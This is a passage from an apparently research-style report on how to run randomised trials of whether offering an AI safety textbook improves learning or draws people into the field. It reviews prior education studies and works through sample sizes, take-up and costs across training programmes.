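The closest precedent is a trial of a course rather than a book. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people who want to work on helping animals, offered an online course of about nine weeks. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports that 321 people applied and the charity invited 161 of them, chosen at random. The other 160 got an apology and served as the comparison group. Of those invited, 120 did at least a tenth of the course and 42 finished it.

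Six months later the invited group reported more promising changes, for example in their career plans. But more people in the comparison group did not reply, so the two sets of replies may have come from different kinds of people. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The charity also checked LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which avoids the problem of missing replies, though many career changes take longer. Setting up and running the course took about ten weeks of one person's time, so a small organisation can manage a trial like this.

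Education researchers have compared textbooks with other materials more directly. Stelzer, Gladding and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing the efficacy of multimedia modules with traditional textbooks*, randomly assigned 63 physics students to textbook extracts, narrated animations with built-in questions, or a printed script of the animations. Among the 45 who finished, the animation group scored 75% on a test immediately afterwards and the textbook group 63%. Two weeks later the scores were 70% and 57%. The script group scored in between, which suggests that part of the textbook's disadvantage came from how it presented the material rather than from being in print.

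Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, tested a Google tool that turns textbook chapters into quizzes, slides and audio lessons. Several of the researchers work at Google. Of 60 students aged 15 to 18, half read a chapter as a PDF and half used the tool. The tool group scored 77% and the PDF group 68%. Three to seven days later, the scores were 78% and 67%. All the students with the tool had used its quizzes, so practice at answering questions may explain some of the gap. The researchers tested only whether the tool was better, which gave a p-value of about 0.03. Testing whether it was better or worse would double that to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their follow-up is worth copying, because 58 of the 60 students, who were each paid $115 to $160, completed the later test.

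*Comparing Student Learning From and Perceptions of Open and Commercial Textbook Excerpts* (2019) describes a fair way to write such a test. A sociology professor took five questions from each textbook's question bank, and students could find all ten answers in either excerpt. The 144 students averaged about seven out of ten with both books.

These experiments measure what people learn when they read for pay or course credit. The same people may not open the book at home. Half of the students who finished Stelzer's study said they never read their own physics textbook. *Do You Always Need a Textbook to Teach Astro 101?* (2013) reports similar exam scores in an astronomy course before and after the textbook became optional, although the students were different each term.

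Two trials of free schoolbooks came closer to a real giveaway. *The permanent input hypothesis* (Sabarwal, Evans and Marshak) found that giving textbooks to primary schools in Sierra Leone had no effect on pupils' performance. The University of Cape Town's *Are Textbooks Really a Bad Buy?* (2025) points out that many headteachers had stored the books. In Kenya, the official textbooks were in English and far too hard for most pupils, and only the top 40% benefited. An AI safety organiser should therefore record who opened the book, and plan a separate comparison for people who already know some machine learning.

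### How many people a comparison needs

To estimate a share p to within d, with 95% confidence, she needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

replies. The worst case is p = 0.5, and for a margin of 5 points (d = 0.05) this gives about 385. The formula assumes that those who reply are a random sample. If keen readers reply more often, a bigger survey repeats the same error more precisely.

Comparing two groups takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

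n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 20% of participants would normally be working on AI safety a year later, and reading the book raises this to 30%. If everyone offered the book reads it, each group needs about 290 people to detect the increase.

If only 40% read it, the other 60% stay at 20%, and the share for the whole group is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%. The measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so each group needs about 1,700 people. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* approximates this figure by dividing the original sample by the square of the difference in take-up between the groups, which gives 290 ÷ 0.4², or about 1,800.

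Take-up in the comparison group matters as well, because some people without the offer will read the book anyway.

| Read it after the offer | Read it without the offer | Visible difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 points | 290 |
| 75% | 0% | 7.5 points | 500 |
| 40% | 0% | 4 points | 1,700 |
| 40% | 10% | 3 points | 3,000 |

The rule is too pessimistic if the people who would gain most from the book are also the most likely to read it. In one World Bank example, a trial's chance of detecting an effect falls from 99.7% to 64.7% when take-up halves, but only to 90.4% if the people who still take part are those who would gain most. An organiser can't count on this, and J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, warns that optimistic guesses about take-up can leave a study far too small.

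The World Bank advises getting take-up to at least 75 or 80%. The organiser could ask participants beforehand whether they have time for a book, and hold the draw only among those who say yes. The result would then apply only to willing readers, though they are the people a book is meant for.

Comparing test scores takes fewer people. If δ is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ δ² people. A gap of 0.7, roughly what Stelzer and colleagues found, takes about 32 people per group, and a gap of 0.3 takes about 175. With 16 people per group, as in their study, a trial can reliably detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more. Small trials therefore tend to overestimate the effects they find.

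Assigning whole discussion groups instead of individuals requires a larger sample, because people in the same group influence each other. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation between people explained by their group. With eight people per group and ρ at 5%, the sample has to be about a third larger.

### What one programme can answer

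*2022 AI alignment course* reports that BlueDot's alignment course that year had 450 applications and 342 participants. AI Safety Collab has averaged about 90 people a round. The table compares the numbers needed with cohorts like these. The textbook rows include the extra third for discussion groups.

| Question | People needed in total | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants had opened a given book, to within 5 points? | 385 replies | One large course, if 86% of 450 applicants reply |
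| Does a textbook track raise test scores by 0.3 standard deviations? | 470 | One large course over two rounds |
| Does a textbook track raise completion from 54% to 64%? | 1,000 | AI Safety Collab, in about 11 average rounds |
| Does the offer of a book, which 40% read, raise the share in AI safety work from 20% to 24%? | 3,400 | Ten courses the size of BlueDot's in 2022 |

Smaller programmes can still answer the reading questions about their own applicants. If a programme has only 450 applicants, 208 random replies give the same 5-point margin for those applicants, though not for newcomers in general. A reading group of 35 can find out why its members stopped reading, but shouldn't publish percentages.

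Most programmes would need to work together to measure whether a book leads people into the field, though BlueDot might manage it alone in about two years if it included most of its courses. The others would have to agree on the same book, questions and follow-up date. Each programme should randomly choose which of its participants to offer the book, then calculate the difference between those participants and the rest. The programmes should then average their differences, giving larger programmes more weight. Pooling all the participants instead could exaggerate the book's effect. If a fellowship full of committed people offered the book to most of them and a beginners' course offered it to few, the people offered the book would be more committed to begin with.

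At $15 a copy and $20 a reply, the trial with 3,400 people would cost about $93,000, excluding salaries. That is in the same range as the Atlas team's request for a year or less of work on its textbook. The application questionnaire would cost about $7,700 for 385 replies, or almost nothing if applicants answer it unpaid.

A funder could also pay for a pilot before committing to the full trial. Offering 100 newcomers a book and paying all of them to say how much they read would cost $3,500. If 40 of them read it, true take-up is probably between 30% and 50%, and the full trial would need between 1,100 and 2,900 people per group. If only 10 read it, the funder can drop the trial and look for a shorter book or a different way to get people reading.
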